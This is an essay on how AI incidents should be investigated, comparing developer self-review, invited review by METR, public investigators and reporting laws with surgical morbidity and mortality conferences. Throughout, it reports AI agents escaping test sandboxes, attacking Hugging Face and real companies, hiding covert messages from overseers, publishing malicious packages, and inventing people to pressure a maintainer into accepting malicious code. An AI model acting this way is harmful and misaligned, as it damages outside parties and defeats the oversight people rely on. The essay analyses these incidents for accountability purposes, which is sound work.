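Anthropic could reply that every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A parliamentary committee might be even easier to break into. But if Anthropic won't show the evidence to elected representatives even in confidence, the only outsiders who can check METR's reading of it are the ones Anthropic chooses.

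Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had raised a related worry in September, writing in a personal capacity. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that talk of outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra doesn't think anyone can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. A financial auditor can give a short verdict because other accountants know roughly how the auditor reached it. In AI, other researchers need to see the evidence, partly to work out what a competent reviewer should do with it.

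### METR's independence

Critics such as SE Gyges question whether METR is independent enough for this work. They point to its social ties with AI companies, its staffing, and a company's ability to revoke its access.

Some of the ties are old. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and separated from it in 2023. In 2022, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the centre. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic.

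That connection is fairly distant, and METR has since found many other donors. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does use their free computing credit, as it did at OpenAI.

Rules about money don't cover friendships or careers. Few people can do this work, and many of them know one another. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, worked on the Hugging Face review as a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR, and METR now lists him among its own staff. He moved between two research groups, not from a developer to an evaluator, but his move gives some idea of how small the field is. Reviewers may be friends with the people under review, or may later apply for a job with them, which could make it harder to write that one of them made a reckless decision.

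Access is probably the more serious problem. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so it could afford to do without Anthropic's free credit, but it can't buy Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic itself holds that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does fairly well on the financial part, but it is harder to see how METR could be operationally independent of a company whose permission it needs to do the work.

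Not all of METR's reviews of Anthropic have been gentle, which suggests that METR is not very afraid of losing access. In May 2026 it wrote of the company's February risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Among other things, it found that a survey Anthropic relied on was little use as evidence because of its sample size and the way the company had framed it. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access for eleven weeks.

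So METR has not lost its access over its criticism so far. But it was criticising an argument about risk. A finding that managers had ignored a warning before a serious incident would test Anthropic's patience more, and could also be used in a lawsuit. METR's reviewers at OpenAI have already admitted that they worried about discouraging future invitations, and that this affected their drafting and editing.

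Defenders of invited review reply that, in practice, outsiders now get more access through a developer's consent than through the law. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, while a parliamentary committee has so far received a polite refusal. If METR had turned down Anthropic's terms, the public would probably not know how close the company's private estimate was to two. The terms also improved within weeks in the autumn of 2026, after Anthropic signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators.

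This is a good reason for METR to accept the invitation. It is a weaker reason for governments to require nothing more, because it compares invited review only with current laws. A developer can also decline to invite anyone, or stop inviting a reviewer who has become inconvenient, and would be most tempted to do so after an incident it had good reason to hide.

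## The case for a public investigator with legal powers

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI don't think a developer should decide whether outsiders investigate it. In a September 2026 opinion piece for The Guardian, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they compare AI incidents with plane crashes and chemical explosions, which government experts investigate with the legal authority to demand evidence. They argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to do the same for the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent."

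A company that can refuse an inquiry can also limit it. OpenAI set the dates that METR's review covered, and Platformer reported that the three outside researchers worked on it for six days. A reviewer who finds such terms too restrictive can do little except withdraw.

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, has staff who can examine the systems involved, and can work with outside experts such as METR. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, talk to employees and hire specialists. Aircraft operators must preserve the wreckage and records.

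A duty to preserve evidence could matter even more in AI. The evidence from an AI incident includes the model, and METR's reviewers could not run the model behind most of the attacking agents because OpenAI had deactivated it. A public investigator could have ordered OpenAI to keep it available.

The proposal also includes limits meant to reassure developers. An investigation could begin only after a clearly defined trigger and would have to be confined to that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take priority so that a company did not face overlapping inquiries.

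Before the incidents of 2026, policy researchers had recommended an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents and suggest safety measures. They wanted the law to require companies to report certain incidents, partly because voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed many incidents. They also wanted the public to be able to submit reports.

Without such an agency, people who wanted an investigation in the summer of 2026 had to ask for one. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) urged Congress to investigate the Hugging Face attack. MeriTalk reported that a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration to investigate it with independent auditors. In a letter that Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released on 9 September, the senator asked OpenAI to list every occasion on which its agents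 had escaped containment. He also asked how the company had missed nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents posted on public websites over several weeks, and whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood Research could see. These are good questions, but the letter was not a subpoena, so OpenAI could choose how fully to answer them.

### Licensed verifiers

Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, start from a similar complaint in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026). They argue that if OpenAI or Anthropic had kept quiet about the July incidents, no independent institution would have discovered them. This is truer of Anthropic's intrusions than of the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face announced that attack five days before OpenAI admitted its part.

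But Freedman and Hadfield support the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would license independent verification organisations rather than create a state investigator. Technical experts at these organisations would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield hope a market for this work will develop, as it did for financial audits, and that insurers will eventually rely on the results.

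A verifier of this kind is more like a building inspector than a fire investigator. Regular inspections might catch a badly isolated test environment before a model gets out of it. After an escape, somebody still has to establish what happened, and Freedman and Hadfield don't propose giving verifiers the power to compel evidence about an incident. A market also brings back the problem of money, because a strict verifier may lose customers if developers can choose a competitor. The licensing body would have to be willing to stop licensing the lenient ones.

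California has already legislated for something similar. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### What the law requires now

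Congress has not passed a law that defines AI incidents or establishes how companies should report them and who should investigate them, as Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) explains. The White House's AI framework has no process for public reporting. The binding rules come from the European Union's AI Act and state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

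| Law | Who must report | To whom | How fast | Must anyone else investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; the code allows 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | No, but the Commission may |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an authority such as the police, if lives are in immediate danger | No |
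| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |

The European duty to report depends on what counts as a "serious incident", and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains why companies may be unsure. Legislators wrote the definition for finished AI products and never adapted it to the models they are built on. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach that causes no physical damage arguably fits none of these categories. Serious breaches do count under the Commission's interpretation and under the code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, but neither interpretation binds a court.

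OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It apparently did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of code, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that the unclear definition may partly explain this. The Act may also apply only to models on the EU market, and an unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. LawAI argues that the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, probably brought the incident within the Act. If internal models had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report.

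The Act lets the Commission demand documents and test a model, either itself or through outside experts. That makes the Commission the closest thing to a public investigator under any of these laws, but it doesn't have to use these powers.

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" the same way, as Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. For example, a developer has to report the theft of a model only if somebody dies or gets hurt as a result. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but the developer has to report it only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

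In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the Hugging Face attack met these conditions, partly because the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. By September, they were citing METR's finding that the agents had. Some of the evidence needed to decide whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report therefore came from a voluntary review. The condition about catastrophe is still as hard to judge. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that the state did not require a report.

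A report under California's law may not contain much. The developer must state when the incident happened, why the law covers it and whether the company was using the model internally, and give a "short and plain" description. According to LawAI, the law doesn't authorise the Office of Emergency Services to require a technical investigation or even a follow-up report. The public gets an anonymised summary once a year.

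LawAI has drafted the missing legal powers. Under its draft, the office could compel records and testimony, order a developer to investigate specific questions, examine the systems with outside experts, and publish its findings. Developers would have to keep the evidence for five years and report any autonomous cyberattack by a model, even if it caused no harm.

California may change its law soon. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom ordered the rules in September after the rogue AI incidents, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. In November his administration recommended wider incident reporting, mandatory outside oversight and a power to shut down dangerous models. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on these recommendations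 and that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised "full incident reporting". The legislature has not yet passed the bills.

A bipartisan group in Congress has proposed a cyber and AI review board. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported the bill on 18 November, during a run of technology outages. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The board's powers and members would largely determine whether it could do what Arnold and Llerena want. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 to study major hacks, had no subpoena power and included technology executives.

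### Expertise and secrets

A government may lack the people to investigate AI incidents, since most experts on frontier models work for the companies that build them. Arnold and Llerena concede that states will often lack the expertise to handle national security questions, and they propose a federal body that hires outsiders. Freedman and Hadfield think METR, Apollo Research and some cybersecurity and audit firms already have much of the skill required.

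This is a good answer, but it means that a public investigation might employ the same few people who now do invited reviews. If METR's staff are too close to the companies, a government contract won't change that. It would give them a legal right to the evidence and a client other than the developer. But they would probably still want the developer to invite them for other work, and might feel less free than an investigator employed by the government.

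Developers also worry about leaks. A public investigator would hold details that rivals and hackers would want, such as how a company trains its models and how its agents broke into other systems. The worry is reasonable. In October 2026, a leak from the US Department of Homeland Security exposed staff members' contact details and sensitive information about their jobs. Arnold and Llerena would restrict investigators to the incident and protect confidential material by law. Such a law might deter an official from leaking, but it would do little against a foreign intelligence service. Investigators would therefore be wise to read the most sensitive records on the developer's own computers and copy as little as possible.

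### The UK government's own incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, is evidence that a government can build the necessary expertise. But governments can also cause AI incidents. In August 2026, AISI had to disclose one from its own cybersecurity testing.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that AISI gave to seven models over 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

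AISI openly acknowledged its own part in this. It had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible unless the agent exceeded its limits. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. Its technical report lists five possible contributing factors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

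The public account still reads in places like a company's. AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but by its own dates the agents' misbehaviour had begun three days earlier. It calls itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices". It says "we" did not revisit the decision on internet access, without saying whose job that was. It plans to have METR review the incident and is working out the scope of the review with METR, much as a developer would.

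A body that runs its own tests therefore can't be the only public investigator, because someone else must investigate when those tests go wrong. A regulator has a similar problem if it approved the system that failed. The NTSB is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines. A federal AI investigator would need to be just as separate from the agencies that test and regulate models, and would need the power to compel evidence from them as well as from companies.

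### Causes and liability

Legal powers could also make staff less candid. Investigators can subpoena an engineer's messages, but they can't make her volunteer that she had a bad feeling about a test. If she expects a lawsuit, she will probably bring a lawyer and answer only what they ask.

The strength of this objection depends on what the government wants the evidence for. Investigators may be trying to find out why something failed and how to prevent it from happening again, or whether somebody broke the law and should be held liable.

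The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI to determine liability. In October, CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the commission had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

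The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already compel evidence about AI incidents, but only to find out whether a company's practices were unfair or deceptive. Suppose a developer told its customers that it tested its models in isolation, and a model then got out through a previously unknown flaw. The FTC would ask whether the developer had misled its customers. If it had not, the commission might close the case without explaining how the model got out, and other developers would learn nothing about the flaw.

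Governments can protect candour by keeping the search for causes separate from court cases. US law stops people from using the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Under the EU's code of practice, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests going further with a safe harbour, as in aviation, that would protect those who report from sanctions. But with such protections, the victims of a break-in may be unable to use the best account of it in court, and a reckless company may escape a fine by reporting promptly.

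LawAI's proposals for California would need similar protection, because they would let the Office of Emergency Services both compel testimony and share its incident reports with the federal government. An engineer ordered to testify would want to know whether her answers could reach the FTC.

### Where the three views part

Supporters of self-investigation, invited review and public investigation disagree on these points:

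- Does involvement in a failure distort the report, even when the insiders mean well and nobody will punish them?
- Do outsiders see more, or do they miss too much because they don't know the system's history?
- Does it matter who chooses and pays the reviewer, or can licences and rules about money keep a reviewer honest whom the developer has picked?
- Does the method matter more than the person? If the usual methods tend to stop at the engineer who made the mistake, a public investigator who uses them will stop there too.
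- Do legal powers help, if they produce more documents but make staff less willing to talk?

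## Do people report their own failures fully? Evidence from hospital conferences

For about 90 years, doctors have held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they discuss deaths and complications such as a wound infection or a blood clot after an operation. A death or an infection also leaves traces in hospital files that other people can read. Researchers have compared those files with what doctors brought to the meetings, which is a fairly direct test of the claim that insiders find most serious failures themselves.

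### Codman and the end result system

In the 1910s Ernest Amory Codman, a surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, complained that hospitals did not find out whether their treatments worked. He wanted them to follow every patient long enough to find out, and to ask why when a treatment failed. He called this the end result system. Each patient had a card listing the symptoms, the diagnosis the surgeon acted on, the treatment, any complications, the final diagnosis and the patient's condition each year afterwards.

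Codman tried this at a small private hospital he opened in 1911. When a result fell short, he put a code for the cause in the margin. The codes covered errors of skill, judgment, care and diagnosis, as well as incurable disease and what he called "the calamities of surgery". His first patient, a man with painful indigestion, got the code for a diagnostic error because Codman had operated for an ulcer and found none. Russell (2025) counts 123 adverse outcomes among the 337 patients whose results Codman published, in *The evolution of the surgery morbidity and mortality conference*.

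Codman (1918) argued in *A Study in Hospital Efficiency* that hospital staff would not review their own results unprompted, because the work was slow and unpaid and few surgeons had results so much better than their colleagues' that they would welcome a comparison. Trustees audited the hospital's money but not its treatment. He proposed that trustees, administrators and doctors form a committee to review the cards that recorded patients' results. He admitted that readers had only his word that his own report was accurate, and wished that trustees would audit such reports as they did the accounts. But he thought that publishing his failures discouraged him from deceiving anyone, whereas at the big charitable hospitals "the privacy maintained as to their results encourages deception." Defenders of the blameless postmortem believe almost the opposite, that people are more honest in private.

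Codman's campaign went badly. In 1914 he resigned from Massachusetts General in protest at its promotion of surgeons by seniority. On the day he heard the hospital had accepted his resignation, he applied to be surgeon-in-chief, arguing that his patients had done better than other surgeons' (Donabedian, 1989, *The End Results of Health Care*). The following January he chaired a medical society meeting and unveiled a cartoon that showed Boston's wealthy residents as a bird with its head in the sand, kicking golden eggs to Harvard's doctors while the hospital's trustees wondered whether they could afford to tell the truth. He lost the chairmanship, his teaching post at Harvard, many friends and some of his income. Two weeks before he died in 1940, Massachusetts General's trustees called him a "champion of truth", according to When and Where in Boston's *Codman (Ernest) is born in Boston*.

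Supporters of private review can argue that Codman failed because he tried to shame people, and Russell more or less agrees. But Codman's colleagues had been free to study their bad results for years before he insulted anybody, and by his account they hadn't done so.

### How the conference works

Russell credits the founding of the conference to a group of anaesthetists in Philadelphia, who began meeting in 1935, mostly to discuss deaths soon after surgery. The anaesthetist involved presented the case, but only if willing, and the surgeon could choose whether to attend and comment. Some writers credit Codman instead. Russell disagrees because Codman judged his own cases and addressed the public, while the conference depends on discussion among colleagues. By 1983 the body that accredits medical training in the United States had made the conference part of its standards.

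A surgical department typically meets every week to discuss cases. Residents (doctors training in a speciality) or attending surgeons (the senior doctors responsible for the patients) pick the cases. *Analysis of Human Performance Deficiencies Associated With Surgical Adverse Events* describes the meetings at three hospitals affiliated with Baylor College of Medicine, which cover a summary of all the week's operations and have senior trainees present the adverse events in depth. Colleagues ask questions and usually settle on a cause. So the people who pick, present and judge a case mostly belong to the same department.

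Some departments try to make this easier on the presenter. At the University of New Mexico, interested surgical faculty take turns as moderator, and any discussion that could lead to punishment happens elsewhere, in confidence (Russell, 2013, *Improving surgery*).

UCSF's *Study reviews discussion of medical errors at hospital conferences* (2003) explains that the law also bars plaintiffs from using these discussions to support a malpractice claim. Doctors at a conference have most of what defenders of self-investigation ask for, including expert colleagues, privacy and some protection from lawsuits, so we would expect them to report their own failures fully if people do so anywhere.

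### Cases that never reach the conference

Almost 90 years after Codman resigned, surgeons at Massachusetts General checked the reporting at their own conference. *Identification of Surgical Complications and Deaths* (Hutter, Rowell and colleagues, 2006) compared the conference's cases with data from the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP), a register of surgical results. Residents and attending surgeons in general surgery had reported the cases between July 2002 and June 2003. For the register, a nurse whose work was subject to national audit had reviewed 1,439 patients, about a quarter of the total.

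The conference recorded 53 deaths among 5,905 patients, or 0.9%. The nurse found 28 deaths in the smaller sample, or 1.9%. The complication rate was 6.4% in the conference and 28.9% in the register. The conference missed roughly half of the deaths and three-quarters of the complications.

The Hospitalist's *Deaths, Complications Missed in Meetings* breaks down the 14 deaths in the sample that the conference missed. Seven patients died after moving to a medical service or going home, six died of their disease, and one had incomplete data.

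None of this suggests a cover-up. The seven patients had left the surgeons' care, and perhaps nobody told the surgeons. The six deaths from disease are harder to judge. David Flum, a surgeon who commented on the findings, pointed out that some patients had conditions discovered only during the operation, such as a bowel that had died completely, and that not every death offers a lesson. That is fair, but if the surgeons left out a death because they blamed the disease, the people closest to the case had already decided that the surgery wasn't at fault, and their colleagues had no chance to question that decision. Codman also had a code for incurable disease, but he used it on a published case, where readers could disagree with him.

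*Measuring postoperative complications in general-surgery patients using an outcomes-based-strategy* (Feldman, 1997) found something similar on one general surgery service, using a database of 311 patients from October 1995 to May 1996. Of the 106 patients with complications, the surgeons presented 29 at their weekly meeting. They presented 15% of the patients with the mildest complications, about a third of those with the most serious non-fatal ones, and 87.5% of those who died. The last figure is rough, since it probably means seven patients out of eight, but it suggests that surgeons are much better at reporting deaths than complications. The Boston surgeons reported a smaller share of deaths, perhaps partly because the nurse there also counted patients who had died after leaving the surgeons' care.

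A third comparison, from a urology department in 2004, has the lowest figures. Miller, Filson and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing performance of Morbidity and Mortality Conference and National Surgical Quality Improvement*, treated the register as the correct count and found that the conference picked up only 47 of 347 complications. The odds that a circulatory complication reached the conference were about 11 times the odds for a urinary one, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 54. Urinary complications may have been reported less because they were milder, not because urologists were reluctant to discuss problems with the organs they operate on.

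| Comparison | Independent count | Deaths that reached the conference | Complications that reached the conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter and colleagues | 1,439 patients | About half | About a quarter |
| Feldman | 311 patients | 87.5% | 27% of affected patients |
| Miller and colleagues | 176 patients with complications | Not given | 25% of affected patients, 14% of complications |

Outside counts also miss events. OR Manager's *Surgeon-reported complications vs AHRQ PSIs for identifying adverse events* (2018) describes a comparison of surgeons' reports with federal safety indicators across 6,563 hospital stays. The surgeons reported 11 genuine events that the indicators should have detected but did not. Pressure ulcers and some bloodstream infections appeared only in the indicators.

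A count of injured patients also misses mistakes that happen to cause no injury. Bernstein (2016) gives the example of a surgeon who fails to give a patient treatment to prevent blood clots. The mistake will not come up at the conference or appear in a register of complications unless the patient gets a clot, and the surgeon could repeat it many times before a patient gets one. Similarly, a count of harms would miss an AI model that leaves its test environment and damages nothing.

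### Errors that nobody calls errors

Even when a case reaches the conference, it can also be poorly explained there. For *Discussion of medical errors in morbidity and mortality conferences* (2003), Pierluissi, Fischer and colleagues trained doctors to observe conferences at four US teaching hospitals in 2000 and 2001. The observers watched 332 case presentations, 100 in internal medicine and 232 in surgery, and noted whether the patient had been harmed, whether an error had caused the harm, and whether anyone discussed it as an error.

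| Finding | Internal medicine | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with an adverse event | 37% | 72% |
| Cases with an error that caused one | 18% | 42% |
| Harmful errors that people discussed as errors | 48% | 77% |
| Errors that people attributed to a particular cause | 38% | 79% |

The internal medicine conferences spent three times as long on each case as the surgical ones, but 43% of that time went to invited speakers. According to UCSF, someone who regularly attended the internal medicine conferences would hear seven errors discussed a year, compared with 44 for a surgeon. But in both departments, the senior doctors leading the discussion seldom said outright that they were talking about an error, and seldom admitted making one themselves.

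Physicians also seemed more comfortable discussing other people's errors. Of the ten cases in which they discussed an error, four involved mistakes by another kind of specialist, such as a radiologist or a surgeon, compared with nine of 80 at the surgical conferences. Ten cases are too few to prove much, but a developer that writes at length about a contractor's misconfigured server and only briefly about its own training methods may also be more comfortable discussing other people's errors.

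The researchers suspected that much of the difference between the departments came from a rule requiring surgical conferences, but not those in internal medicine, to present and discuss all deaths and complications every week. But the surgeons at Massachusetts General presumably worked under the same rule two years later, and about half of their patients' deaths were missing. The rule may have made surgeons more willing to talk about errors, but it gave no one a way to identify the patients they had left out.

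These observations are more than 20 years old. They also depend on how nine residents judged what counted as an error, and reviewers often disagree about that. Robert Wachter, a patient safety expert at UCSF, already thought in 2003 that the conferences had improved since the observers visited.

### Which errors surgeons forgive

The sociologist Charles Bosk spent 18 months in the 1970s among trainee surgeons and their teachers. In *Forgive and Remember*, he divides their errors into four kinds. Technical errors are failures of skill, such as a badly tied stitch, and judgmental errors are wrong decisions about treatment. Surgeons expected both and generally forgave them if the person admitted them promptly and didn't keep repeating them. They were much harder on normative errors, which are failures of conduct, such as hiding a complication from a senior surgeon. Quasi-normative errors were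 breaches of a particular senior surgeon's preferences, such as using a technique that he disliked but another preferred. A junior who made too many errors of conduct could lose the chance of a career in surgery.

Surgeons who punish concealment more than clumsiness give juniors a good reason to admit mistakes, which is roughly what Allspaw wanted at Etsy. But senior surgeons decided what counted as bad conduct, and juniors were in no position to accuse them of it.

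Seniors, by contrast, could "wear the hair shirt", which meant standing up at the conference and taking the blame for their own errors. According to Russell, surgeons who would not do this risked exclusion by their colleagues. Even a sincere confession can end the discussion too early. Once a respected surgeon has shown his honesty by telling the room that a death was his fault, a resident who depends on him for a reference is unlikely to ask whether he had been too tired to operate or why the hospital had let him.

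The chief's opinion can have the same effect, as the surgeon Pauline Chen describes in *Morbidity and Mortality*, published in Virginia Quarterly Review. When she was a second-year resident, a patient recovering from cancer surgery pulled out his breathing tube at night and died. No one saw him do it in his corner room of a temporary intensive care unit. Chen had to present the case, and before the meeting she dreamed so vividly of loosening his wrist restraints that she no longer knew whether she had done it. She gave a flat, impersonal account in the meeting, and she doesn't describe telling anyone about this doubt.

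After many questions, the chief of surgery said he had talked to the nurses and doctors involved. He blamed the temporary unit, saying nobody could have monitored such a patient properly in that room. Others murmured agreement, another surgeon mentioned a patient of hers who had been poorly monitored there, and Chen went back to her seat.

The chief may well have been right. He had focused on the conditions the frightened junior worked in rather than on her, as a good blameless postmortem should. But in Chen's telling, nobody asked who had decided to put intensive care patients in that room, or why the other surgeon's experience had not led anyone to stop. As chief of surgery, he might have had to answer those questions himself.

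Surgeons disagree about whether they blame the system too much or too little. Russell worries that blaming the system has become too easy. He cites an analysis of more than 9,000 operations in which errors of technique were by far the most common, while only 2% of errors were system failures. He also cites evidence that residents who blame the system are less likely to change how they work. Seth Landefeld, the senior researcher on the observation study, thought by contrast that doctors looked at the individual and ignored the surrounding conditions.

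The 2% figure deserves some caution because many complications may have been missing from the data before anyone classified their causes. The complication rate in that analysis was 3.4%, while the nurse at Massachusetts General found 29%, though different operations and definitions could account for some of the gap. A profession's habits probably also affect which causes its members identify. Surgeons learn to take personal responsibility, so they may attribute complications to technical errors. Software engineers, who learn to look for missing safeguards, may excuse a reckless manager.

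### Whether better-run conferences help

Hospitals can improve reporting fairly cheaply. Massachusetts General spent $100,000 on changes that included an online form with standard definitions, so residents could enter any complication quickly. The hospital also began reviewing its register results at the conference, alongside figures from other hospitals. McVeigh, Waters and Murphy (2013), in *Increasing reporting of adverse events to improve the educational value*, tested a form modelled on the register with general surgery patients. The form produced 547 reports of complications, compared with 316 under the usual system.

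Better reporting can make an organisation look worse. *Disclosure and reporting of surgical complications* (Stahel, Flierl and Smith, 2010) describes an orthopaedic department that introduced confidential reporting during operations and discussed the reports in a structured conference. The doctors felt that care improved, but the number of reported errors also rose significantly, which could have lowered the department's quality rating. An AI developer that searches its logs thoroughly faces the same problem when journalists compare its incident count with that of a competitor that hasn't searched its own logs.

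It is harder to tell whether patients benefit. On the service that Feldman studied, surgeons received feedback on their results, and the share of patients with complications fell from 41% in the first part of the study to 29% in the second, but there was no comparison group. *At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, a review of the research, includes a 2009 study that attributed a 40% fall in gross mortality to surgeon report cards based on the conference. Gross mortality is not adjusted for how ill the patients were, so healthier patients could explain part of the fall.

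Some recent reviews are more encouraging than others. Samost-Williams, Rosen and Hannenberg (2023), in *Perioperative team-based morbidity and mortality conferences*, reviewed conferences for the whole operating team and found general improvements in safety and teaching, especially where people prepared the cases, used a standard format and had a good facilitator. Steel, Janda and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Review of Morbidity and Mortality Meeting Standardization*, found 824 studies, but only 16 met their criteria, and 13 of those were surveys. Surveys can show whether doctors like the new format but not whether they miss fewer cases. A newer study by Dermody, Thorne and Morrison (2025), *Improving the quality of surgical morbidity and mortality conference*, tested a standard template by rating presentations on eight points, which is also weak evidence about harm to patients.

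Another review, *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference*, describes a Canadian model that combines careful case selection, a facilitator, and a way to send problems to a committee that can act on them. The review concludes that the research does not yet support any single design, partly because many studies leave out basics such as who attends and how cases are chosen.

The best evidence supports using a standard list of what to report. A neutral moderator may also help, but hospitals usually introduce one along with several other changes, so it is hard to know how much the moderator adds.

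### What carries over to AI developers

The share of cases that surgeons missed does not carry over directly to AI developers. Surgeons depended on somebody noticing a complication and remembering to report it, while a developer keeps transcripts and can search them all with software. A developer may miss fewer incidents, at least of the kinds it thinks to look for. But Anthropic missed a batch of test runs that contained a fourth intrusion, much as the Boston surgeons missed the seven patients who died after leaving their care. In both cases the insiders had no obvious wish to hide anything, and they missed what was outside the area they searched.

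Hospitals could discover this because they had a list of patients that didn't depend on anyone admitting a mistake. The nurse could start from all the operations, including those that had apparently gone well. Nobody outside an AI developer now has a similar list of its model runs, but the developer could give an outsider a complete one and let them choose which runs to read.

Reading a sample would not be enough, though. The nurse needed only a quarter of the patients because complications were common. Anthropic first found three intrusions in 141,006 test runs. If each had happened in a single run, a random quarter of the runs would have contained fewer than one on average. An outsider looking for rare incidents would need to search every run and know that the list of runs was complete.

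In most respects, developers also have more reason than surgeons to understate their failures. A developer, unlike a surgeon, owns the product involved, and it publishes its postmortem for anyone to read. Codman thought surgeons had money at stake in their reputations, but what they say at a conference is normally kept confidential and out of court. If surgeons still avoid calling an error an error despite that protection, a developer's public account is unlikely to be franker.

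Doctors already have a form of the protection proposed for AI companies that report early and candidly, and they still left out most complications. Such a safe harbour may well make people more candid about the incidents they report, but regulators who offer one should also ask for the full list of runs, so that somebody can check for unreported incidents.

A complete list of cases would not correct a bad explanation of a case that insiders had already found. A nurse with a register would certainly have found the death of Chen's patient, but finding out who had approved the corner room would have required someone who could question the chief of surgery and did not work for him.

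## How Anthropic's account of its models' intrusions changed

Anthropic explained its models' intrusions twice in the summer of 2026, working mostly from the same logs. By September it had given up the explanation it offered in July. The two reports are a good test of how far insiders correct themselves when they re-examine their own cases.

### The July explanation

On 30 July Anthropic reported three intrusions over six test runs. In each run Anthropic had given the model a hacking exercise against a fictional company and told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the test environment, built by the outside firm Irregular, did have internet access. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated that explanation the same day. Anthropic does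 not explain in either of its reports what the two companies had misunderstood.

The three models behaved differently once they reached the internet. Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target, recognised that it was real and attacked it anyway. Mythos 5 published malicious software to a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. An unreleased research model broke into a company's systems, realised that the company was real and stopped.

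Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. It was somewhat optimistic because the newest of the three models had behaved best, but it warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

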